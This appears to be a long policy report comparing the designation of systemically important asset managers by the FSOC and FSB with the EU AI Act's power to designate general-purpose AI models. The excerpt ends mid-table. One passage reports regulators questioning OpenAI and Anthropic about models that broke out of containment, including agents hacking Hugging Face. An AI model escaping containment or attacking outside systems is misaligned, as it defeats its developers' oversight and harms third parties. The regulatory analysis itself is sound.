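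According to the FSOC's 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, the FSOC would consider designating a company under the 2019 guidance only if a risk "cannot be, or is not, adequately addressed" through an activity-based approach. It expected to do so rarely, for instance when no financial regulator had authority over a company's products.

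This test was less strict than the FSB's because the words "or is not" would let the FSOC designate a company if a regulator had the power to deal with a risk but failed to use it. Under the FSB's wording, a possible rule could count as a reason not to designate even if nobody had written it.

The FSOC gave two reasons for putting activities first in 2019. It wanted to avoid distorting competition by burdening one company and not its rivals, and it thought existing regulators usually knew more about the companies and products concerned. If Borio and colleagues are right, the competition argument is weak, because good activity rules would also be stricter for dominant firms.

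The point about expertise is stronger, at least when one regulator covers the whole activity. But if hedge funds, insurers and banks all made the same bet with borrowed money, several federal agencies and the state insurance regulators would have to write compatible rules, and the FSOC could not make any of them do so.

The FSOC can only recommend rules to its member agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* explains. The Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* found that in 15 years the FSOC had used its formal power to recommend reforms to agencies just once, for money market funds in 2012. The FSOC's main binding power is designation, the one tool that did not depend on another agency's cooperation. The 2019 guidance therefore required the FSOC to try persuasion before designation.

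In November 2023, under a different administration, the FSOC replaced this policy with its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). The FSOC no longer had to try activity rules first, and it dropped a commitment to weigh the costs and benefits of each designation. It said that the change would help it respond to threats whatever their source.

The change did not lead to any designations. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, reviewed the process from December 2019 to July 2024, which included four years under the 2019 policy and about eight months under its replacement. The FSOC's committee on designations was supposed to meet every quarter, but according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), it never met because the FSOC had not selected any company to consider. The inspectors suggested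 changing the committee's charter to require meetings only when a company was under detailed review.

The audit is good evidence that formal rules were not the only obstacle to designation. The 2023 guidance made designation easier, but officials still had to want to designate a firm, and they had little more than a year before another change of administration.

### The 2026 proposal

On 25 March 2026 the FSOC voted unanimously to propose new guidance that would largely restore the 2019 policy, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Business groups had asked for a change the previous summer. They included the US Chamber of Commerce and the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and other private funds, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

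The FSOC would again start by looking for dangerous products and practices across the financial system, and would normally work with existing regulators to deal with them. It could also write to a regulator about a risk and ask it to explain by a set date what it planned to do. This would put some pressure on a slow agency, but the FSOC still could not order it to act.

#### Costs, benefits and the chance of failure

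Under the proposal, the FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, including any effect on the price of credit and economic growth. If the case for designation rested on the harm a company's distress would cause, the FSOC would also assess how likely that distress was. The FSB had deliberately left likelihood out of its definition of a systemic firm.

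Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion, and designation would halve the chance of failure. Designation is then worth $500 million a year if the annual chance of failure without it is 1 in 1,000, but only $100 million if that chance is 1 in 5,000. If designation cost $300 million a year, it would pass a cost-benefit test in the first case and fail in the second, but nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare event precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

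The FSOC recognised part of this problem. It said it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, because failures are hard to predict, and that it would consider benefits it could not quantify. A company could still challenge every estimate. If the FSOC relied on the other legal ground for designation, a company's size, connections and activities, it would not need to estimate the likelihood of distress, but it would still have to show that the benefits justified the costs.

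#### A gap between "significant" and "severe"

The proposal sets a higher threshold for designating a company than for acting on an activity. The FSOC would work with regulators on a risk that could do "significant damage" to the American economy, but would designate a company only over a threat of "severe damage". The 2023 framework had a lower bar for designation, which required only that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy.

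Under its own guidance, the FSOC could use designation as a backstop only for severe risks. If a regulator refused to act on a danger that was significant but not severe, the FSOC could not respond with designation.

#### The off-ramp

The main addition to the 2019 policy is an "off-ramp", as GRIP's *FSOC seeks comment on proposed interpretative guidance for nonbank designation* calls it. After a preliminary review of a company, the FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. It would generally expect them to deal with serious risks within 180 days, not counting any time required for legal procedures.

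For some companies this could work better than designation. A manager that had guaranteed too many share loans might reduce its guarantees within 180 days, and the FSOC would have removed the danger without years of supervision or a court case. The threat of designation would give the company a reason to cooperate. The threat would be less useful against a manager whose importance came from its size or from the number of firms that used its software, since the manager could not easily change either in that time.

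#### Support, opposition and delay

ICI, the American funds' trade association, applauded the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and called on the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would require the FSOC to consider alternatives before designating a company. That requirement was dropped in 2023, and putting it into law would make it harder for a later administration to drop again. BlackRock also backed the proposal in May 2026.

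Critics objected to the loss of a power that reaches well beyond asset managers. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) argued that the FSOC would erode its own authority to protect the financial system from insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms.

The FSOC had not finished the guidance by the autumn of 2026. Its staff presented the public comments at a meeting on 15 July, and the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) said work on a final version would continue. Paul Atkins, now chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was among the members present. In 2013 he had signed the former regulators' letter against treating asset managers like banks.

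The FSOC met again on 29 September and discussed household finances and changes to bank supervision, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), but there was no sign of a vote on the guidance. Until the FSOC adopts a final version, the 2023 policy remains in place, and the FSOC can still designate an asset manager without trying activity rules first.

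## Whether activity rules dealt with the risk

Three shocks between 2020 and 2022 tested the approach that replaced designation: the rush for cash at the start of the Covid pandemic, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos, and a crisis in British government bonds. Central banks had to step in during two of them. This is a poor record for rules meant to make the system safer, but designating the largest asset managers would not necessarily have worked better.

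Some of the activity rules were badly designed, and others were sensible but countries never put them into force. Some problems would also have been beyond the reach of any list of large managers.

### The rush for cash in March 2020

Investors withdrew a record $240 billion from American taxable bond funds in March 2020, according to estimates by the research firm Morningstar in InvestmentNews' *Cash is king as investors flee bond funds, active equities in March* (2020). That was half of the $479 billion the funds had taken in over the previous 14 months.

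Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are treated by many investors like bank accounts, took in $685 billion overall. But that money went to funds that buy government debt, while investors rushed to withdraw from funds that lend to banks and companies. Between 11 and 24 March, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of assets, from the American funds in this second group that were open to large investors.

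Even government bonds became hard to sell. The FSB later found that open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw on request, were net sellers of government bonds in most countries because investors were withdrawing money. Hedge funds added to the selling in the United States and the euro area but were net buyers in Britain. The banks that trade these bonds did not add to the selling, which the FSB attributed partly to the stronger capital and liquidity they had built up under the post-2008 reforms.

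The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month. It also lent banks money to buy assets from money market funds, and on 23 March it promised to buy corporate bonds for the first time. Investors began returning to bond funds weeks before it bought any corporate bonds.

#### Bond funds

The 2017 recommendations on liquidity mismatch applied directly to bond funds, and the United States had already acted on the problem. In October 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) limited hard-to-sell assets to 15% of a mutual fund and required each fund to manage its liquidity risk. The main parts of the rule were in force for large funds by mid-2019.

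At the same time, the SEC allowed funds to use swing pricing, which lowers the price departing investors receive so that they pay the cost of selling assets to repay them and have no reason to hurry. But swing pricing was optional, and by late 2022 no American mutual fund had used it. A fund that adopted it alone would have had to change how it collected orders from brokers, and would also have risked looking worse than its competitors.

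European funds used swing pricing widely. Dunhong Jin, Marcin Kacperczyk, Bige Kahraman and Felix Suntheim found that swing pricing and similar methods reduced withdrawals from British-regulated corporate bond funds during market stress. But an earlier comparison of Luxembourg and American funds, by Ulf Lewrick and Jochen Schanz, found that the benefit disappeared during the market turmoil of 2013. Swing pricing probably helps, but it is unlikely to stop a worldwide rush for cash.

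For bond funds, the activity rules addressed the right problem but were too weak. Designation would have added little. Only a handful of bond funds were above the $100 billion threshold in the 2015 draft, and the withdrawals affected hundreds. Extra capital at BlackRock or Vanguard would not have produced cash for departing investors. Requiring their funds to hold more liquid assets would have, but such a rule would have made more sense if applied to every fund with the same mismatch.

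The best argument for designation from the March 2020 crisis concerns hedge funds. Some had borrowed heavily to bet on small differences in government bond prices, and had to sell when those differences widened. The 2015 draft's test for private funds might have led supervisors to question the largest of these positions before the crisis, but the FSB had shelved that test along with the one for managers.

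#### Money market funds

IOSCO issued separate standards for money market funds in 2012. For these funds, an activity rule probably made the run worse. The SEC's 2014 reforms let a fund charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if the assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total. This power was meant to stop runs, but it gave investors a reason to withdraw before the fund reached that threshold.

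Suppose a fund has $10 billion, of which $3.2 billion is in these weekly assets. If investors withdraw $300 million and the fund pays them from its weekly assets, it has $2.9 billion left out of $9.7 billion, which is just under 30%. Funds had to publish these figures daily, so investors could see them and had a reason to withdraw before the fund fell below 30%. Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found that in March 2020 investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to the 30% line.

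The SEC removed the link between the 30% line and these restrictions in July 2023. Other countries have been slower to act. The FSB proposed reforms for money market funds in 2021 and found in a 2024 review that countries had made inconsistent progress, Investment Executive reported. The FSB did not assess in that review whether the reforms work, leaving that for 2026, according to Crane Data.

Designating managers would not have corrected a badly designed rule. A designated manager's funds would have had the same 30% line.

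### Archegos, 2021

Archegos was the family office of Bill Hwang, an American trader. A family office is a firm that invests one family's money. By March 2021 Archegos had about $36 billion of its own and positions worth about $160 billion, mostly in a few companies' shares. It held them through total return swaps, contracts under which a bank passes on the gains and losses on shares in return for a fee. The banks owned the shares, so Hwang's name did not appear on public registers, and each bank saw only its own part of the total.

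When some of the shares fell that month, Archegos could not pay its margin calls. The banks sold the shares they were holding, and those that sold last lost the most. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and nearly $3 billion at Nomura. No central bank had to intervene.

The 2017 recommendations on leverage applied to funds. Archegos had no outside investors and was exempt from registering with the SEC as an investment adviser, so it was not a fund in the usual sense. It was also well below the $400 billion threshold for private funds in the 2015 draft. Officials could have added it as a smaller firm of concern, but they would first have needed to know about its positions, and Hwang had misled even his own lenders. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2024.

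Archegos would therefore not have been on a list of large asset managers, but Credit Suisse had been on the FSB's list of systemic banks since 2011. Designation didn't stop it from lending recklessly to a client that had paid it less than $20 million in fees the year before. The bank had enough capital to absorb the loss. Two years later, after more scandals and heavy withdrawals, UBS took over Credit Suisse in a rescue backed by the Swiss state.

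Better information was the obvious remedy. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring anyone with a very large position in such swaps to report it publicly, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### The gilt crisis, 2022

British pension schemes owe their members payments for decades to come. The present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall, so many schemes hedge by holding long-dated gilts (UK government bonds), which also gain value when rates fall. To hedge fully without putting all their money into gilts, they used funds that borrowed to buy more gilts. The industry calls this liability-driven investment, or LDI.

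Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million from pension schemes, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts. If gilts lose a fifth of their value, the fund's gilts are worth £240 million, which leaves £40 million for its investors after subtracting the debt. Its leverage has doubled from three times to six, and its lenders want more collateral. If it can't get cash from the pension schemes in time, it has to sell gilts, which pushes the price down further.

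This happened after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Over four days, the interest rate on 30-year gilts rose more than twice as much as in any similar period since 2000. Fund managers told the Bank of England that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts quickly, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day. It bought £19.3 billion before stopping on 14 October, and had sold all of it by January.

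Higher interest rates had reduced the value of the pensions the schemes had promised, and many schemes were better off than before. They were not insolvent, but the problem was raising cash quickly. This was hardest for pooled funds, which were only about 10% to 15% of the LDI market but served many small schemes whose trustees needed days or weeks to find the money.

#### Measuring a danger without limiting it

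Unlike Archegos, the pension schemes' borrowing clearly fell under the 2017 recommendations on leverage, and the Bank of England had examined it as early as 2018. But nobody had set a minimum buffer large enough for the shock that came. The Bank's *Assessing the resilience of market-based finance* (2021) included a joint review with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of liquidity mismatch in funds, but the trouble 14 months later came mainly from debt.

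The activity rules failed mostly because of their design, since regulators could follow a recommendation to monitor leverage and still leave the funds exposed. The funds' location made the problem worse, because most of the pooled funds were legally based in Ireland and Luxembourg, whose regulators were not responsible for the gilt market.

Regulators responded with a rule for every fund of this type. In March 2023 the Bank of England recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise of at least 2.5 percentage points in gilt yields. Ireland and Luxembourg set the minimum at three points in April 2024.

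Of the three episodes, this one best supports examining large managers closely. BlackRock, Legal & General and Insight Investment ran most of the LDI business, so a supervisor with a full view of those firms might have noticed how many funds would have to sell the same bonds on the same day. But the 2015 draft might have excluded Insight because its parent, BNY Mellon, was already a designated bank, and the pooled funds were far too small for the fund test. Designation could have helped a supervisor find the problem, but fixing it would still have required the same remedy, a bigger buffer in every LDI fund.

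### What became of the rules

The SEC tried to strengthen its fund rules after March 2020. In November 2022 it proposed making swing pricing mandatory, with a "hard close" that would require orders to reach the fund by a fixed time each day. The proposal would also have required funds to keep at least 10% of their assets highly liquid. The industry widely opposed swing pricing and the hard close, partly because brokers and retirement plans often pass on orders hours after the market closes.

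In August 2024 the SEC adopted only new reporting requirements and some guidance, as K&L Gates' *Checked Swing* (2024) explains. The agency left the rest on its agenda for a possible new proposal in spring 2025, though remarks by its chairman and staff suggested it was moving away from mandatory swing pricing.

The international bodies went further, at least in their recommendations. The FSB (2022) found "meaningful progress" in carrying out its 2017 recommendations on liquidity mismatch, but decided they needed to be more specific about the results it wanted, and revised them in December 2023. Funds that mainly hold assets that become hard to sell under stress should now offer daily withdrawals only if departing investors bear the cost of their withdrawals. Funds with 30% or more of their money in assets that are hard to sell even in normal times should not offer daily withdrawals.

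IOSCO published guidance on swing pricing and similar tools at the same time, and in 2025 it updated its own liquidity recommendations. According to JD Supra's *IOSCO final report and guidance for liquidity risk management for CIS*, the update added measures such as delaying withdrawals and closing a fund to new money.

The FSB took longer to address leverage outside the banks, publishing nine recommendations in July 2025. They still started with monitoring, but this time the FSB also listed ways to reduce leverage, including higher margins on trades, direct limits on what a fund may borrow, and stricter terms for very concentrated positions. Countries can choose among them, and the FSB set no common limit. Its annual report for 2025 still listed leverage at some non-banks and liquidity mismatch in funds as risks that "warrant continued monitoring". FSB (2026) used much the same words about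 private credit.

Investment Executive reported that the FSB and IOSCO promised to review countries' progress on the 2023 recommendations by the end of 2026, and to assess by 2028 whether the reforms have dealt with the risk. That assessment would come 13 years after the FSB said it would return to designation for any risks that activity rules could not handle.

The evidence on bond funds now points more to poor implementation than to a bad idea. The United States, which has the world's largest fund industry, has never required the measure that regulators think most likely to work. Some American officials still want tougher rules of this kind. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in *Deregulating in a financial boom* (2026) that regulators should keep bank rules strong and do more about unsafe practices outside the banks. However, the SEC regulates most of the funds in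 question.

### Aladdin and the return of designation

None of the three shocks began with the failure of a large manager. But one manager, BlackRock, poses a risk that has little to do with fund withdrawals. Other institutions use its Aladdin software to see what they own, estimate their risks and process trades. Clients use it to manage $25 trillion of assets, according to a company statement in Zawya's *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure scalable cloud infrastructure*. If it stopped working during a market panic, many large investors would be unable to see their own positions at the same time.

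The FSB's 2017 recommendation on operational risk addressed firms as asset managers, but the danger here comes from BlackRock as a technology supplier. The European Union and Britain have since created regimes for critical technology suppliers, and in both, officials designate the firms covered.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Its criteria for designating critical technology suppliers include how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, and how easily they could find an alternative. These criteria closely resemble the FSB's impact factors. Officials identified candidates from financial firms' own registers of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They designated 19 companies in November 2025.

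A 2023 law lets Britain's Treasury designate "critical third parties". HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four, all cloud companies, with effect from 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock, on 17 November.

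| Main business | EU list | UK list |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Networks and data centres | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange | None |
| Financial data, software and payments | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

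BlackRock is missing from the EU list, possibly because DORA exempts financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms. If so, the exemption leaves a gap in oversight when an asset manager is also a major supplier. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that some companies left off the list could arguably qualify, and the authorities update it every year. In the meantime, they will oversee part of the infrastructure Aladdin runs on, because BlackRock planned to offer new clients, from the second half of 2026, a version hosted by Amazon Web Services, which is on the list.

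An official body has now named BlackRock as important enough to carry extra duties, an outcome the company fought from 2013 to 2015. This time it said it looked forward to working constructively with the regulators. The new duties are much narrower. British regulators can demand information, test how well Aladdin would cope with a disruption and write rules for critical suppliers, but they oversee only the services that matter to the whole system. The regime does not require BlackRock to hold bank-style capital, and it does not change how the company's funds pay departing investors. The regulators also want to recover their costs and are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to do so, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

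If hundreds of investors rely on the same software to measure risk, they may all sell at the same time, even if the software works perfectly. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, oversight covers only the resilience of the services, which includes outages but not this kind of herding.

Still, regulators have returned to designation for the one risk that is clearly tied to a particular firm, and the EU may add other kinds of supplier to its list. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They had not designated any and gave no timetable.

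### Two proposals in between

The critical-supplier regimes do not cover hurried asset sales, the danger that worried the FSB most. In *Asset Managers, Systemic Risk and the Need for Tailored SIFI Regulation*, Joeri De Smet, a legal researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, proposes a form of designation focused on such sales. De Smet would designate a manager only if it could significantly affect trading volume in several markets whose securities are widely held. The FSOC would choose the firms in the United States and the European Systemic Risk Board would choose them in the EU, but securities regulators would supervise the chosen firms.

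A designated manager selling off a large position in one of those markets would have to spread the sale over 90 days. De Smet would not require extra capital. He argues that activity rules cannot stop or soften a fire sale in advance, and accepts that his rule would sacrifice some competition and investor protection for stability.

De Smet's proposal avoids the industry's best objection, since it doesn't depend on the manager failing or on capital being useful. It would also work well for a manager that chose to sell $9 billion of bonds in a thin market, because the market could absorb $100 million a day much more easily. But in March 2020 and September 2022 the sellers had little choice. A fund whose investors want $2 billion tomorrow cannot take 90 days to raise it unless it can also delay paying them, and an LDI fund that made its lenders wait for collateral would have defaulted. Other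 traders might also work out what was happening and sell first. The rule is a sensible answer to a dominant manager choosing to sell, but such a choice has not yet caused a crisis.

Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, predicted in 2015 that any new rules for asset managers would apply to activities. In *Congruent Financial Regulation* (2021), he and the Yale economist Andrew Metrick argue that regulators should constrain economically similar activities to a similar degree, whatever kind of firm carries them out. The rules need not be identical, but a business should not be able to escape them by moving from a bank to a fund.

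Archegos shows what this could mean. An American who borrows from a broker to buy shares must normally put up half the price. Credit Suisse let Archegos put up as little as 7.5% for much the same exposure through swaps. If the 50% requirement had also covered swaps, Archegos's $36 billion would have supported at most $72 billion of positions rather than $160 billion. The banks would have enforced the limit on each trade, so regulators would not have needed to know that Archegos existed.

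A minimum collateral requirement for anyone who borrows against government bonds could have restrained both the hedge funds of 2020 and the LDI funds of 2022 in the same way. But congruent regulation requires several agencies to agree on what counts as similar, and in the United States the FSOC can only recommend that they do. Congruent regulation would also not address the risk from Aladdin, which comes from how many institutions depend on one supplier, not from how much anyone has borrowed.

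## How the EU can designate an AI model by judgment

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model normally falls into this systemic-risk category because its training took a huge amount of computing power, which leaves officials little to decide. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the computing threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

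The Commission's power to designate an AI model by judgment is the closest AI counterpart to the power that the FSB and IOSCO drafted for asset managers. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power.

### The computing threshold

Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's current version, puts a model in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Officials are meant to assess capabilities with technical tools, including benchmarks.

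The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves without a new law.

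Article 52 gives the provider, usually the company that developed the model, two weeks to notify the Commission. The two weeks start when the model meets the capability test or when the provider learns that it will, so a company may have to report a model before training ends.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It has to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company might therefore succeed by showing that its expensive model turned out to be mediocre, but probably not by showing that a very capable model has few customers. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, the model stays in the category.

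### The criteria for judgment

For a model that does not meet the capability test, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training, or estimates of its cost, duration or energy use
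- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
- its performance on benchmarks, including how autonomous it is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold is low, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses, but a model that reaches it satisfies only one of the criteria. The Act assigns no weights to the criteria, and its explanatory text calls for an "overall assessment", as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* notes.

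A 2023 compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, initially classified models by their training compute and number of business users. The final Act kept compute as a trigger but made the number of business users a matter for judgment.

### How a case can start

The Commission can begin a case on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel that advises it. It can also designate a model that its provider should have reported but didn't.

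Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give the panel's reasons and the relevant facts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers, and requires more than half of them to support an alert. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for the Act, has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to investigate or close it. This deadline does not apply to designation, and the Commission does not have to designate a model even if the panel is worried about it.

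The panel may also struggle to gather evidence. A third of its members must support any request for confidential information from a provider, and the AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. These limits matter most for models below the threshold, whose providers may have published little about them.

### What designation requires

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) also lists duties to report serious incidents and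 protect the model against theft and misuse.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. It includes a measure on deciding who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for this measure. Providers can rely on an approved code to show that they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). That regulation amended other parts of the Act but did not change the designation procedure.

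The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office was to help providers comply during that year, according to EUbusiness. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

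Martino Lena argues that providers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, civil society groups wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to verify claims about computing power, among other things. Their concern also applies to designation, because the main trigger is a number that the provider calculates.

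### How a provider can challenge a decision

If the Commission designates a model by judgment, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as the provider losing most of its business customers or much better models coming out. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to go to court.

Under the EU treaties, a company can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, normally within two months. A provider that waited for the six-month review would therefore miss the deadline for challenging the original decision. Going to court does not suspend the decision unless the judges order a suspension.

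Article 52 does not describe a hearing before designation, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them. A provider should therefore have a chance to correct factual errors before it is designated. The FSB's drafts left this to national law.

### An invented case

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The model is far from the best available, but it is cheap and reliable, and 40,000 businesses in the EU use it to answer customers, sort insurance claims and draft contracts.

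1. The company estimates that training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. It would still have to notify the Commission if the model matched the most advanced ones, but tests show that it doesn't, so the company sends nothing.
2. A member of the scientific panel notices how many businesses depend on the model and drafts an alert. If the panel has 60 members, 31 must support it.
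3. The AI Office decides within two weeks to investigate, and asks the company for test results and user numbers.
4. Officials work through Annex XIII. The model's size, training and test results all count against designation. Its reach counts in favour, since it has four times as many business users as the Act requires for a presumption of high impact on the market.
5. The Commission decides whether the model's impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

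Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact, which suggests that a model doesn't need to be exceptionally capable to be designated. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact".

But the Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities". The company could argue that an ordinary model has no such capabilities, no matter how many customers use it. No court has had a designation to review, so the question remains open.

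The Commission would have a much stronger case if it could describe a particular harm. For example, many of the businesses might let the model approve payments, and one flaw would let criminals steal from all of them at once. If officials could show only that the model was popular, they would be wise not to designate it.

If the Commission designated the model, the company would take on the extra duties and could challenge the decision in court. If it didn't, the model would remain an ordinary general-purpose model, and the public might never learn that anyone had raised a concern.

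### The record so far

As of early December 2026, no designation by judgment or qualified alert was publicly known. There was also no sign of the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish.

Even if no alert is public, one may still have been issued. The 2025 regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish various documents, including most of the panel's opinions and recommendations, but does not list alerts among them. A designation is less likely to go unseen, because a designated model should appear on the Commission's list.

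The designation process is also very new. The power to designate has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* dates the scientific panel's power to issue alerts to August 2026. The Commission appointed the panel only that June, and its members first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A designation in the first year would have created duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

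Since then, the AI Office has been busy with more urgent matters. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke out of containment, and the panel contributed some of the questions. Uuk mentions one incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission wants to know how many such incidents there were, whether they affected the EU and what the companies have changed.

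These companies' leading models are probably well above the computing threshold, so the Commission doesn't need to designate them by judgment. But *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the incidents have raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that exclusion covers an escaped model, the Commission could not designate it, however dangerous it was. However, the duty to notify can begin before a model is finished, which suggests lawmakers did not mean to ignore everything that happens before release.

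### How the power compares with the FSB's method

| Point | FSB and IOSCO, 2015 draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What officials designate | A fund or an asset manager | A model, whose provider then has extra duties |
| Numeric trigger | Size and leverage figures that decide which entities officials assess | 10²⁵ operations, which puts a model in the category unless its provider can rebut the presumption |
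| Room for judgment | Wide for every entity | Narrow above the threshold, wide below it |
| Who decides | The home authority recommends, then the FSB and national authorities agree on a list | The Commission |
| Are the duties known in advance? | No | Yes, in outline |
| Is it law? | No, countries would have had to put it into effect | Yes, it is binding across the EU |

Crossing the FSB's numeric threshold would still have left officials to make the case for designation, whereas the provider of a model above the AI Act's threshold has to explain why the model is safe enough to leave out. The Commission has to make the case itself only for models below the threshold, using a list of unweighted criteria, which is roughly the position the FSB's members would have been in.

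But such a designation would need fewer people to agree, because the Commission, unlike the FSB, does not need the consent of a provider's home government. It does not need the scientific panel's consent either.

An argument like the one that asset managers rarely fail would also be irrelevant under the Act, because an AI model can qualify even when it works as intended and its provider is profitable.

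If the Commission designates models one at a time, customers can move to other models, a drawback BlackRock pointed out for funds. A provider might train a successor to a designated model, and customers might switch to the successor. If the successor was also below the threshold, the Commission would have to make its case again. A test for the whole company would avoid this problem, but it might also burden harmless models.

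The Act already sets out the duties, so providers can't complain, as BlackRock did, that officials are choosing whom to regulate before deciding what for. But those duties are the same whatever the reason for designation, whereas the FSB had planned to fit its duties to the danger. The company in the invented case would have to test its model for dangerous behaviour and guard it against theft, even if the Commission's main worry was that 40,000 businesses would be stuck if the model stopped working. The general duty to reduce systemic risks might be broad enough to require a backup plan, but none of the listed duties explicitly requires one.

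## Whether AI developers could defeat designation in the same way

AI developers would find it harder to defeat designation in the European Union than asset managers did internationally. The EU's AI Act is already law, its duties are known, and the European Commission can designate a model without any other authority's agreement. But developers know much more about their models than officials do, and companies have delayed other parts of the Act. If the Commission never uses its power to designate a model by judgment, developers may not need to defeat it.

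Seven conditions helped the asset managers, and most of them do not hold for AI developers in the EU:

| Condition in 2015 | AI developers in the EU in 2026 | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|
| The method was unfinished | The law is in force, but its criteria for judgment have no weights | Mostly the Commission |
| Nobody had specified the duties | The Act and a code of practice set them out | The Commission |
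| A friendly regulator claimed the field | No rival regulator has come forward | The Commission |
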